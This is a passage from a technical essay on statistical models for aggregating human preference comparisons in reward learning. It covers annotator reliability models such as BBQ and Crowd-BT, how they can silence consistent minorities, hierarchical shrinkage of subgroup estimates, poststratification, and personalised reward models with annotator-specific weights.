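where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the annotator made. With a q of 0.8 and a utility difference of 2, choosing the better item gives a γ of 0.88 and choosing the worse one gives 0.49. The second step re-estimates the utilities, counting each choice as γ of a vote, and sets each annotator's q to roughly the average of their γs. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, though the procedure can stop at a local optimum.

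Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that ignores who the rater is, and with Google's implementation of Crowd-BT, which they describe as simplified. They resampled the raters thousands of times and counted how often each method picked the same best item as a reference ranking. The table shows results for five of their eight datasets.

| Dataset | Raters | Ignoring raters | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
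|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE (chatbots) | 1,977 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| ConHa (image compression) | 40 | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| IHQ (image compression), all raters | 112 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| IHQ, raters who passed vision checks | 50 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| IHQ, the other raters | 62 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

BBQ helped most where rater quality was poor. Screening the raters worked about as well as modelling them, since every method did well on the screened group. The gain was also mostly limited to the top item. Over the whole ranking of the IHQ items, the three methods agreed almost equally well with the reference, each with a Kendall's tau of 0.92 (1 means identical rankings).

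Some of BBQ's advantage may not come from modelling raters. In a sensitivity check on the full IHQ data, a stronger prior on the items let the model that ignores raters find the best item in over 99% of resamples, though the rest of its ranking got slightly worse. On ConHa, the same change raised that model's success rate at finding the best item from about 56% to 73%, compared with about 78% for BBQ. Two of the three researchers also worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of rater evaluation and paid for the IHQ study.

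The IHQ raters judged which of two compressed images looked more like the original, a question that nearly has a right answer. For four of the eight datasets, the reference was the ranking from the full data. A method that gives dissenters less weight can score well against that reference whether or not they are careless.

### A consistent minority

Suppose 100 annotators each compare responses A, B and C many times. Eighty of them have utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for the three responses, and the other 20 have utilities of −2, 0 and 2. Everyone is equally careful. Each annotator in the majority chooses A over B 88% of the time and A over C 98% of the time, while each annotator in the minority chooses B over A and C over A at those same rates. The average utility difference between A and B across all 100 annotators is 0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 2 = 1.2.

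| Model | Estimated lead of A over B | What happens to the dissenters' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 0.79 | They count as cast |
| Multiplier, β positive | 2.0 | Ignored, with β near 0 |
| BBQ | 2.0 | Ignored, with q near 0 |
| Crowd-BT | 2.0 | Reversed, with η near 0 |
| Two latent classes | 2.0 for 80 people, −2.0 for 20 | They count as the minority's preferences |

The reliability models assign the majority's utilities to everyone. Under complete pooling, dissenters' votes for C over A still reduce A's lead, but Crowd-BT counts them as votes for A over C. Recruiting more dissenters therefore increases the model's confidence in A, and feedback from the minority would push a chatbot trained on these utilities further from what the minority wants.

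Crowd-BT's likelihood doesn't favour the majority, because all the probabilities stay the same if every utility changes sign and every η becomes 1 − η. A ranking with A on top and 20 saboteurs therefore fits as well as one with C on top and 80 saboteurs. Chen and colleagues get the first answer by starting the optimiser with every η at 1, on the grounds that most annotators are good. Their fallback is to initialise η from questions with known answers. Where no expert is available, they suggest treating a pair as known if more than ten people judged it and at least 90% agreed, which for preferences defines a large majority's choice as correct.

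A prior on reliability protects dissenting annotators only while they have made few comparisons. If an annotator votes against the majority in 90% of comparisons between A and B, and the utility difference is held at 2, BBQ's prior keeps their q at 0.61 after 10 comparisons, but q falls to 0.13 after 100. More data normally gives an annotator more influence on their own estimate, but here it reduces their influence on the shared one.

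Most real dissent is partial, and Crowd-BT can then discount an annotator's votes even on topics where they usually agree with the consensus. Suppose an annotator sides with the consensus on 90% of factual comparisons and 10% of political ones, and 70% of their comparisons are factual. Overall they agree 66% of the time. If the items in each pair differ a lot, Crowd-BT gives them an η of about 0.66. Each of their votes, including the factual ones, then shifts the log-odds that one item is better by ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66, which is 70% less than the 2.2 for someone with an η of 0.9.

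### Reliability predicted from annotators' characteristics

The same ambiguity affects the reward model in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025). The model uses the multiplier formula with a single reward for everyone, but makes β a weighted sum of annotator characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with chatbots. One weight is fixed to set the scale. The fitting algorithm alternates between small improvements to the reward and to the weights, and the theory provides confidence intervals for both. In 2,000 simulated datasets, 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true value 95% to 96% of the time.

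Liu, Lu and Sun then applied the model to PRISM, converting annotators' scores for chatbot responses into 42,306 paired comparisons. Relative to the baseline groups, the estimated β was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models and 0.16 higher for those in the United States. It was only 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers. They interpret these differences as differences in rationality.

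The differences in β could equally be differences in taste. If the shared reward mostly reflects what older American participants like, their choices will follow it more closely and their β will be higher, even if they are no more rational than anyone else. The model can't test this, because it attributes all disagreement with the shared reward to β. The intervals also look too narrow. The one for ages 55 to 64 runs from 0.277 to 0.289, but the formula treats all 42,306 pairs as independent. The pairs come from at most 1,500 people, and many share a response.

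In the practical test, the method chose among several responses to the same prompt by taking the one whose confidence interval had the highest lower end, rather than the one with the highest estimated reward. A separate reward model gave these cautious choices higher scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the gain in the basic version was between 0.7% and 2.2%. Both selection rules used the same fitted rewards, so the result supports taking uncertainty into account but doesn't show whether letting reliability vary helps.

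### Evidence that separates error from disagreement

In the example with three responses, a dissenter differs from a random clicker in several ways. The table averages over the three pairs.

| | Majority member | Dissenter | Random clicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer when asked again | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Makes a cycle among A, B and C | 3% | 3% | 25% |
| Later choices match the favourite shown by their earlier ones | 91% | 91% | 50% |
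| Agrees with a dissenter | 15% | 85% | 50% |
| Agrees with a majority member | 85% | 15% | 50% |

A reliability model with one shared ranking measures reliability mainly by the last row. The first three rows measure how consistent annotators are with themselves, and the dissenter does as well on those as anyone else.

Repeating questions is the most direct check. With ten repeats, a dissenter would have roughly an 80% chance of matching at least eight of their earlier answers, and a random clicker would have about a 5% chance. The two responses should swap sides on the repeat, because otherwise someone who always clicks the left one would look perfectly consistent. Careful annotators can also have low self-agreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is asked,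 to answers that reflect no preference.

Checking for cycles doesn't require repeated comparisons, but the same person must compare at least three responses to one prompt. Predicting a person's choices from their other choices is more widely applicable. A model with feature coefficients can use half of someone's comparisons to predict the other half, even when every prompt is different. If an annotator disagrees with the others, their choices will be predictable from their own other choices but not from the consensus.

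Comparing annotators who depart from the majority with each other gives evidence about their reliability that isn't in any one annotator's data. Two annotators who answer at random agree with each other about half the time. If twenty annotators depart from the majority in the same direction, they probably have a shared reason and aren't just being careless.

Annotators who disagree consistently could still be mistaken. People who misread the instructions and picked the worse response each time would be consistent, transitive, predictable and in full agreement with each other. So would people who always pick the longer response to avoid reading. In the game data, Paun and colleagues found that confessed spammers put almost everything in the most common category, and that some were right 74% of the time as a result. Check questions in which one response is gibberish help, because someone who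 has the instructions backwards will choose the gibberish and a dissenter won't. To catch people who choose by length, the gibberish should be the longer response. The topics on which annotators disagree also help to tell them apart, since carelessness tends to affect all topics and a difference in values usually affects only some.

### Estimating tastes and reliability together

A fuller model gives each annotator their own utilities and their own reliability:

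P(a chooses i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_a · (u_ai − u_aj)))

with u_ai = μ_i + d_ai as before, and ln β_a drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Fixing every β at 1 gives the random-utility model, which is also what *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* assumes when it gives all annotators noise of the same scale. Setting every departure d to zero gives the multiplier model.

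An erratic annotator with strong preferences can look just like a consistent one with mild preferences, however often they repeat a comparison. Separating reliability from preference strength therefore depends on the priors and on the pattern of choices across pairs.

Suppose ln β has a standard deviation of 0.5 across annotators, and the between-annotator variance τ² is 0.5 for every pair. The average difference on some pair is 1, but one annotator's choices fit a difference of 0.2. Low reliability would explain this if their ln β were 3.2 standard deviations below average. Taste would explain it with a departure of 0.8, which is only 1.1 standard deviations, so taste is the better explanation. But if the annotator's differences shrink by the same amount on ten unrelated pairs, taste would require ten separate departures of that size, all towards indifference, and low reliability becomes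 more plausible. Separating the two explanations therefore requires annotators who have judged many different kinds of pairs and a realistic estimate of how tastes vary.

Replacing the multiplier with BBQ's coin flip makes it easier to tell unreliable annotators from those with weak tastes. Someone who guesses 20% of the time will choose the option they like less at least 10% of the time, however strong their preference. Weak tastes don't produce such a minimum. It is visible only on pairs where the annotator has a strong preference, which check questions provide.

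Psychologists have developed similar models in cultural consensus theory, which jointly estimates a group's shared answers and how well each person knows them when there is no answer key. *Hierarchical Paired Comparison Modeling, A Cultural Consensus Theory Approach* applies the theory to paired comparisons with a Thurstone model. In its strong version, everyone answers from the same consensus values with varying accuracy, much like the multiplier model. The weak version adds small personal deviations from the consensus and a measure of each person's self-consistency, which is tied to how often their choices form cycles. Person-level parameters in cultural consensus models can be random effects that depend on known characteristics, as in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling for Test Theory Without an Answer Key*.

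Small deviations around one consensus can't describe a group with opposite values, so Anders and Batchelder let subgroups have different consensus values and sort people into them as part of the fit. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) do the same for answers on a continuous scale. Both models are for ratings, but the idea can be applied to comparisons by combining latent classes of utilities with a reliability parameter for each annotator. The 20 dissenters would then form their own class, and each one's estimated reliability would depend on how well they agree with that class.

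If no other annotator shares a person's views, the model has no class for that person. We can then distinguish them from an unreliable annotator only by checking that they answer repeated comparisons consistently and make predictable choices, which requires far more comparisons from them than from someone whose views are common.

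## What shrinkage does to subgroup estimates

People with unusual views often share them with others of the same age, country or religion. If the data include such characteristics, a hierarchical model can estimate what each subgroup values on average, and the estimates for small subgroups can draw on data from the rest of the population. This can also make a small subgroup look like everyone else when it actually differs.

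### The weight on a subgroup's own mean

The subgroup forms a third level between the annotator and the population. For a single pair of items, A and B, let m_g be the mean utility difference in subgroup g. This is the mean over everyone in the subgroup, including the people who took no part in the study. The model is

m_g ~ Normal(μ, τ_g²)

δ_a ~ Normal(m_g, τ²) for each annotator a in subgroup g

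The between-group variance τ_g² is how much the true means of subgroups vary, and τ² is now how much annotators vary within a subgroup. Annotators' own estimates have a variance of τ² + V around m_g, so the average of J of them has a variance of (τ² + V)/J. Putting this in place of V in the earlier formula for one annotator gives the weight on the subgroup's own mean:

ω_g = τ_g² / (τ_g² + (τ² + V)/J)

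The rest of the weight goes to the population mean μ. In practice, software fits all three levels together, because individual estimates based on a few comparisons can be infinite.

Suppose the population mean is +0.5, so people on average lean towards A. One subgroup has a true mean of −1.0, so its average member would choose A 27% of the time. If τ² + V is 1.5, the expected estimates for this subgroup are as follows.

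| Annotators from the subgroup (J) | ω_g if τ_g² = 0.25 | Expected estimate | ω_g if τ_g² = 0.05 | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.97 | −0.96 | 0.87 | −0.80 |
| 50 | 0.89 | −0.84 | 0.63 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 0.57 | −0.36 | 0.21 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.0 | 0.09 | +0.36 |

Shrinkage hardly matters with 200 annotators in the subgroup. With eight annotators and a τ_g² of 0.25, the estimate usually has the right sign but understates how strongly the subgroup prefers B, and with three the subgroup looks indifferent.

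The analyst has to estimate τ_g² from all the subgroups together. If most of them are alike, that estimate will be small, perhaps 0.05. With eight annotators, the expected shrunken estimate is then +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Under these assumptions, the shrunken estimate would have the wrong sign in about 98% of samples, compared with about 1% for the raw mean of the same eight people.

### Why more comparisons can't replace more people

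More comparisons per person reduce V but leave τ² unchanged. In the example, suppose τ² is 0.5 and V is 1. A V of 1 corresponds to about four comparisons per person when choices are close to even.

| Annotators | Comparisons each | Variance of the raw mean | ω_g | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.075 | 0.77 | −0.65 |
| 8 | Unlimited | 0.063 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
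| 80 | 4 | 0.019 | 0.93 | −0.90 |

The second and fourth rows both use 320 comparisons, but spreading them over 80 people instead of eight cuts the variance to a quarter. Even if we knew the eight people's preferences perfectly, we still wouldn't know how typical they are of their subgroup.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the corresponding result for choice shares in pairwise preferences. If a share p of the population prefers one response, an estimate of p from m independently drawn annotators who each answer once has variance p(1 − p)/m. An annotator with a stable preference gives the same answer every time, so asking that person again doesn't improve the estimate. If 27% of a subgroup firmly prefer A, an estimate from eight of its members has a standard error of 16 percentage points, however often they answer. Some repeats are still necessary to separate τ² from V.

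### Leaving out a level

Many hierarchical models represent individual annotators but not subgroups. Such a model pulls each annotator's estimate separately towards the population mean, and an analyst who wants a subgroup's view may then average its members' shrunken estimates. In the example, the fitted between-annotator variance would include the variance between subgroups and be about 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Each annotator's own data would get a weight of 0.75/1.75 = 0.43, and the subgroup's average would be −0.14.

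Without a subgroup level in the model, the subgroup's estimate would be −0.14 with either eight or 200 annotators. If 200 people from one subgroup tend to differ from the population in the same direction, that is strong evidence about the subgroup even if each person provided little data, but this model doesn't use it. With a subgroup level, the estimate from 200 people is −0.96.

Leaving out the annotator level causes the opposite problem. It makes differences between subgroups look too certain, because the model in effect counts many ratings from one person as ratings from many people. *Who and What?* (2026) shows this with ratings from POPQUORN, a dataset that records annotators' demographics. When the model had a random effect for each item but none for annotators, the coefficient for Black annotators was 0.183, with a standard error of 0.045 and a p-value of 0.00004. Adding a random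 effect for annotators left the coefficient almost the same, at 0.187, but raised the standard error to 0.160 and the p-value to 0.24. The differences for Hispanic, White, non-binary and 18-to-24-year-old annotators also stopped being significant.

### Which subgroups gain and which lose

As for a single annotator, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

ω_g² · s + (1 − ω_g)² · (m_g − μ)², where s = (τ² + V)/J

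The first term is noise, which shrinkage reduces. The second is bias, which grows with the square of the subgroup's distance from the population mean. With eight annotators and a τ_g² of 0.25, the errors are

| True subgroup mean | Raw mean | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (the population mean) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| −1.0 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Shrinkage cuts the error by two thirds for a subgroup at the population mean but more than doubles it for the outlying subgroup. It increases the error for any subgroup more than 0.83 from the population mean. If subgroup means follow the assumed normal distribution, only about 10% of subgroups are that far away, and shrinkage lowers the average error across all subgroups from 0.19 to 0.11.

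The outlying subgroup's interval is also misleading. The model's 95% interval should contain the true mean for 95% of subgroups overall, but for this subgroup it does so only about half the time. This subgroup's true mean is three standard deviations from the centre of the assumed distribution, and under that distribution only about one subgroup in 370 would be at least that far out.

Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, found the same pattern in simulated clinical trials, which measure treatment effects rather than preferences. In one scenario, a drug works in every subgroup except one, which contains about 300 of the 1,000 patients. For that subgroup, the root mean squared error was 0.20 without shrinkage and 0.22 to 0.31 with it, depending on the method. The 95% intervals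 contained the true effect 95% of the time without shrinkage and 73% to 93% with it. The damage was fairly mild because the subgroup was so large.

When subgroups differ from the overall population, shrinkage distorts the estimates for small subgroups the most, because their own data get the least weight. Minorities are often small subgroups in annotation data, so their distinct views are often the most likely to disappear.

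### Protection against false differences

The main argument for shrinkage is that many differences between raw subgroup means are just noise. Suppose 20 subgroups all have a true mean of +0.5, with eight annotators in each. Each raw mean has a standard error of 0.43, so each subgroup has a 12% chance of seeming to prefer B, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 93%. Shrinkage with a τ_g² of 0.25 lowers that chance to about 35%. If the subgroups really were identical, the estimate of τ_g² would probably be much smaller than 0.25, which would lower the chance further.

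Simulations by Wolbers and colleagues also support this argument. In trials modelled on survival data, every shrinkage method had a lower overall error than the raw estimates in every scenario. Shrinkage reduced the error by 25% to 43% when all subgroups were the same and by 8% to 13% when they differed most. For the subgroup that looked worst in each trial, the root mean squared error was 0.40 without shrinkage and 0.23 to 0.27 with it.

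Shrinkage also helped identify the subgroup in which the drug really didn't work. That subgroup had the worst estimate in 51% of trials without shrinkage and 63% to 67% with it. Shrinkage can help because it moves noisy estimates from small subgroups more than precise ones, so fewer noisy estimates look extreme by chance. It can therefore make an unusual subgroup easier to identify while making the estimate of how much that subgroup differs from the others less accurate.

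Wolbers and colleagues also reanalysed GALLIUM, a lymphoma trial in which the new treatment clearly worked overall, with a hazard ratio of 0.66 (below 1 favours the treatment). Among low-risk patients the raw ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm, but the 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19. The shrunken estimates all suggest benefit, ranging from 0.68 to 0.89 depending on the method and prior. A doctor might withhold a useful treatment from low-risk patients by trusting the raw estimate, or give them one that doesn't help by trusting the shrunken estimates. The subgroup had too few events to show which mistake is more likely.

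One reply is that false differences come largely from searching through many subgroups for the most extreme estimate. A developer who has a prior reason to ask whether one particular subgroup prefers B hasn't picked it for its extreme estimate. A Bayesian would still shrink that subgroup's estimate, since the other subgroups are evidence about what is plausible. But judging how strong that evidence is requires knowledge of the subject and the groups. Recent immigrants may differ from everyone else on immigration, even if the two groups have similar views on cooking.

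Another reply is that average error isn't always the right criterion. If a company is choosing between two safety policies and one would harm a small religious group, a large error for that group may matter more than a modest gain in accuracy for 19 similar subgroups. I think this is a good reason to treat the shrunken estimate cautiously, but it isn't a reason to believe the raw one, which is very noisy with eight people.

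### Better targets and better priors

Shrinkage does less harm if it pulls a subgroup towards something closer to its true mean. Subgroup predictors do this by replacing μ with a prediction based on known characteristics, such as a country's region or main language. Suppose they predict −0.6 for the outlying subgroup, and subgroups vary around their predictions with a variance of 0.10. With eight annotators, the weight on the subgroup's own mean falls to 0.35, but the expected estimate improves from −0.36 to −0.74. If the predictors are useless for this subgroup and predict +0.5, the expected estimate is −0.02, which is worse than the −0.36 obtained without them.

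Demographic predictors may be weak. Raj tested whether six characteristics of PRISM annotators were related to how they used the rating scale. Only the effect of gender remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in annotators' baselines. Baselines cancel out of comparisons, so utilities might be easier to predict.

The prior can also include known relationships between subgroups, for example that neighbouring age groups tend to be similar. Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, found that such priors reduced both bias and variance in simulated surveys.

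Separate variances help when subgroups differ more on some questions than on others. If τ_g² is 0.05 for recipes and 0.25 for politics, a single value estimated mostly from recipes will shrink the political differences far too much. But estimating each variance well requires enough subgroups. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) gives a formula for the error added by estimating the variance. For subgroups of eight annotators in the running example, it implies an average squared error of 0.12 with 22 subgroups and 0.16 with five. With three, the error is 0.19, no better than that of the raw means. Estimates for three age groups therefore depend heavily on the prior for τ_g.

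Morris and Lysy describe a quick check that uses only the raw estimates and their standard errors. For 31 hospitals, the check gave a typical weight of about 0.70 on the common mean, which suggested that partial pooling would work better than either the raw estimates or complete pooling. A value near zero would have meant that shrinkage would help little.

Under a heavy-tailed prior, most subgroups are close to the population mean but a few are far away. Suppose the eight annotators' raw mean is −1.0. A normal prior with a variance of 0.05 gives a subgroup estimate of +0.18, while a Student t prior with three degrees of freedom and the same scale gives −0.31. If the same raw mean comes from only three annotators, the t prior gives +0.21, because three people are too few to show that the subgroup is far from the population mean.

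The trial simulations give mixed evidence on how much the prior's tails matter. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) used the same scenario with one unresponsive subgroup. A heavy-tailed horseshoe prior identified that subgroup 65% of the time, while a ridge penalty, which corresponds to a normal prior, did so only 20% of the time. But Wolbers and colleagues later got 62% with a normal prior whose spread had its own prior. Ridge may therefore have done poorly more because of how it set the amount of shrinkage than because of the normal distribution's thin tails.

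Efron and Morris's limited translation, which caps the shrinkage, is simpler and a good choice for anyone worried about outlying subgroups. One version moves each subgroup's estimate half a standard error towards the population mean, but never past it. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) puts its expected squared error at 1.25 times that of the raw estimate at worst, and 0.42 times for a subgroup at the population mean. In the running example, the error would be 0.23 for the outlying subgroup, instead of 0.47 with full shrinkage, and 0.08 for a subgroup at the mean, instead of 0.06.

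### Combinations of characteristics

Everyone belongs to several subgroups, and models usually add up separate effects for age, ethnicity and so on. If being over 55 shifts the utility difference by −0.3 and belonging to a particular ethnic group shifts it by −0.2, the model predicts a shift of −0.5 for people in both groups. If their true shift is −1.5, an additive model can't represent it, and recruiting more people from both groups will mostly distort the two separate effects. An interaction term with its own variance allows for the difference, and shrinks the estimates for combinations with few annotators towards the additive prediction instead of the population mean.

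*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, the largest recent application to comparisons, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain each talked to two anonymous chatbots at once and then chose the better one or declared a tie. Its additive model, a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, gives each of 28 chatbots an overall utility plus partially pooled adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55, while in Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

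Age probably matters most among these three characteristics, but the comparison may exaggerate how much more it matters than the other two. Each characteristic has its own estimated spread, and the model shrinks differences more for characteristics with a small spread. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so small changes in utility could move them several places in the ranking. The equations include no term for individual participants, some of whom took part more than once, so the intervals may be a little too narrow.

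The prior also favours small differences between subgroups. Its average spread corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 in the log-odds difference between two chatbots, compared with 0.5 in the running example. HUMAINE has at least 1,848 comparisons in each of its 22 demographic strata, which can outweigh such a prior. In a study with eight annotators per subgroup, a spread that small would give the subgroup's own data a weight of less than 10%.

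To check the additive assumption, Petrova and colleagues looked at how often people in different combinations of demographic groups declared a tie. Interactions explained from 7% of the variation (age and politics in the United States) to 50% (politics and ethnicity in Britain). Some of this is noise. The largest interaction in Britain was 8.5 percentage points, but one of the cells, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations, which gives a tie rate a standard error of about 6 points. Tie rates also don't show which chatbot people preferred. Petrova and colleagues kept the additive model because it is easier to interpret and less likely to overfit, but acknowledged that it may miss real interactions involving ethnicity.

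Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted models with and without interactions to safety ratings rather than comparisons. The 252 raters, ten of whom were Indigenous, labelled 1,340 chatbot conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. The models have random effects for raters and conversations, but race, gender, age and education enter as ordinary coefficients with fixed priors. The models don't estimate τ_g², so they don't pool information across subgroups in the way this section describes.

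| | Without interactions | With interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive fit (higher is better) | −47,374 | −47,349 |
| Indigenous raters relative to White raters | 2.27 (1.24 to 4.23) | 1.18 (0.48 to 2.98) |

The second row gives what the paper calls odds ratios, with 95% intervals. Values above 1 mean more ratings of "unsafe". The estimate drops from 2.27 to 1.18 because the coefficient in the model with interactions describes only the reference category (college-educated men in the first phase of data collection), not because of shrinkage. Homan and colleagues say the two models predict about equally well, and they prefer the one with interactions because it gives a more detailed picture.

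The interval for Indigenous raters shows how having few raters limits precision. The estimated standard deviation between raters is about 0.90 on the model's scale. With ten Indigenous and 48 White raters, this variation alone gives the difference between the groups a standard error of √(0.90²/10 + 0.90²/48) = 0.31, which matches the standard error implied by the published interval. The average rater judged about 400 conversations, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of raters. Homan and colleagues therefore recommend large rater pools and, when money is short, fewer items per rater.

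In a rough calculation with the subgroup formula, the published coefficients for the eight racial groups imply a τ_g² of about 0.24 and a weight of about 0.74 for the Indigenous raters' own mean. Partial pooling would reduce their ratio from 2.27 to about 2, so these ten raters, who each gave hundreds of ratings, would keep most of their apparent difference.

The evidence for particular interactions is much weaker. Homan and colleagues highlight that Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less were 3.12 times as likely to report unsafe content, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the estimate is based on at most ten people. The model fitted to all the data has 35 interactions between race and gender, age or education. Only one has a 95% interval that excludes 1, the value for no effect, and one or two would do so by chance. Several combinations that apparently contain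 no raters have estimates of almost exactly 1, with intervals from about 0.04 to 25. These estimates and intervals come from the prior, but a reader who saw only the estimates might conclude that these groups agree with everyone else.

Data cleaning could also matter for a group this small. Homan and colleagues removed 31 raters as unreliable after checks that included unusually frequent disagreement with others, and then manual inspection. Removing even two careful Indigenous raters would have shrunk the group by a sixth.

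### Poststratification and recruitment

Samples rarely match the population. Multilevel regression and poststratification corrects for this in two steps. A hierarchical model first estimates the mean for each combination of characteristics, or cell, such as women over 55 in Scotland. The analyst then averages these estimates, weighting each by the cell's share of the target population. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) credits the method to Gelman and Little (1997).

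Suppose the outlying subgroup has a true mean of −1.0 and makes up 10% of the population but only 8 of 800 annotators, and everyone else has a mean of 0.67. The true population average is 0.9 · 0.67 − 0.1 · 1.0 = 0.50, but the unweighted sample average would be about 0.65. Poststratification with the shrunken subgroup estimate of −0.36 gives 0.56, which is closer but still too high, because reweighting corrects the subgroup's share of the average but not the shrinkage in its estimate.

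HUMAINE uses the same method with census data. Its model is additive, so it needs only the population shares for each characteristic separately. A model with interactions would need the share for every combination of characteristics, and those shares can be hard to find.

Recruiting more people from small subgroups deals with the cause of the problem. The number of annotators needed for a given weight is

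J = [(τ² + V)/τ_g²] · [ω_g/(1 − ω_g)]

In the running example, a subgroup needs 24 annotators for a weight of 0.8 and 54 for a weight of 0.9. If τ_g² is 0.05, it needs 120 and 270. A simple random sample would need about 5,400 people to include 54 members of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, so recruiting them directly and correcting the proportions afterwards is far cheaper. HUMAINE recruited by stratum for this reason, though its researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants.

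*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also warns that uniform sampling leaves rare groups with too few annotations. It considers language models as a cheap supplement to human annotators, but notes that the models' answers may be systematically biased for some groups. Small subgroups would have the fewest human answers for detecting that bias.

### Reporting raw and shrunken estimates

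Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing shrunken estimates next to the raw ones in the usual charts of subgroup results. A typical report for the outlying subgroup with eight annotators would look like this.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | −1.0 | −1.85 to −0.15 |
| Shrunken, τ_g² = 0.25 | −0.36 | −1.00 to +0.28 |
| Shrunken, τ_g² = 0.05 | +0.18 | −0.21 to +0.57 |

Of the three intervals, only the raw one excludes zero. A reader who sees all three rows can tell that the conclusion depends on how similar this subgroup is to the others, which data from eight people can't establish. The table should also give the number of annotators, because 400 comparisons can look like good coverage even when only eight people made them.

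## Reward models with annotator-specific parameters

A list of utilities works for six universities because everyone compares the same six. Chatbot prompts are nearly always new, so a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. It describes each prompt and response by a list of numbers, called features, and gives each feature a weight. In a personalised reward model, the weights differ between annotators:

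r_a(x, y) = (θ + b_a) · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is the list of features for response y to prompt x, θ is the population's mean weights, and b_a is annotator a's deviation from θ. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is the mixed logit described earlier, except that the features come from a language model instead of an analyst.

In practice, φ(x, y) is usually the language model's internal summary of the text just before its final layer. Its entries have no obvious meaning, so suppose the features are just brevity and warmth, with mean weights of 0.2 and 0.5. If one response is one unit briefer and one unit less warm than another, its reward is 0.3 lower, and the average annotator chooses it 43% of the time. An annotator whose weights differ from the means by 0.8 and −0.6 has weights of 1.0 and −0.1. The briefer response then has a reward 1.1 higher, and this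 annotator chooses it 75% of the time.

The possible gain depends on how much people disagree. Of the ten annotators in the earlier example, six prefer A and four prefer B. Giving everyone A matches their choices 58% of the time, while giving each person their favourite matches them 90% of the time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this kind of comparison to argue for rewards that adapt to the user. They also point out that if everyone has the same preferences, the extra parameters bring no benefit and the model may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

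### A quadratic penalty is a normal prior

Each b_a has one entry per feature, often thousands, while an annotator may supply only 20 comparisons. The estimates therefore need some pull towards zero. The simplest way is to maximise

Σ ln P(each choice) − λ Σ_a |b_a|²

where |b_a|² is the sum of the squared entries of b_a.

This penalty is equivalent to treating b_a as a normal random effect. If each entry of b_a comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the log density of b_a is −|b_a|²/(2τ²) plus a constant. Adding that to the log-likelihood gives the objective above, with λ = 1/(2τ²). For a given θ, the b_a that maximizes the objective is the mode of the annotator's posterior. Choosing λ also sets the between-annotator variance. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to a τ² of 1, and a λ of 5 to a τ² of 0.1.

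Ordinary training code can change τ² without anyone noticing, because it usually averages the loss over comparisons instead of summing it. With N comparisons, a penalty weight of λ on the average loss acts like a weight of Nλ on the sum, so τ² is 1/(2Nλ). Raj trained a reward model on 26,876 comparisons from PRISM. For a dataset of that size, a penalty weight of 0.01 looks small but implies a τ² of 0.0019. The annotator in the earlier example, who chose the briefer response in 14 of 19 comparisons, would then have a shrinkage weight below 0.01 instead of 0.79, which is almost complete pooling.

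The units of the features matter too. Measuring brevity in hundreds of words instead of single words makes its coefficient 100 times larger and the penalty on it 10,000 times larger, so the features need a common scale before fitting.

### Too many features for a full covariance matrix

Using a single τ² means assuming that annotators vary equally and independently on every feature. A full covariance matrix Σ could also represent, for example, that people who like brevity tend to care less about warmth. But the survey by Liu and colleagues lists 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, so Σ would have about 8.4 million distinct entries for LLaMA 7B and 75 million for GPT-3. Even for LLaMA 7B, that is more than 300 unknown entries for each of Raj's PRISM comparisons.

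Better data on each person wouldn't solve this. Even if we knew the departures of all 1,500 PRISM annotators exactly, they would span at most 1,500 of the 4,096 dimensions and give no direct evidence about how people vary in the remaining dimensions.

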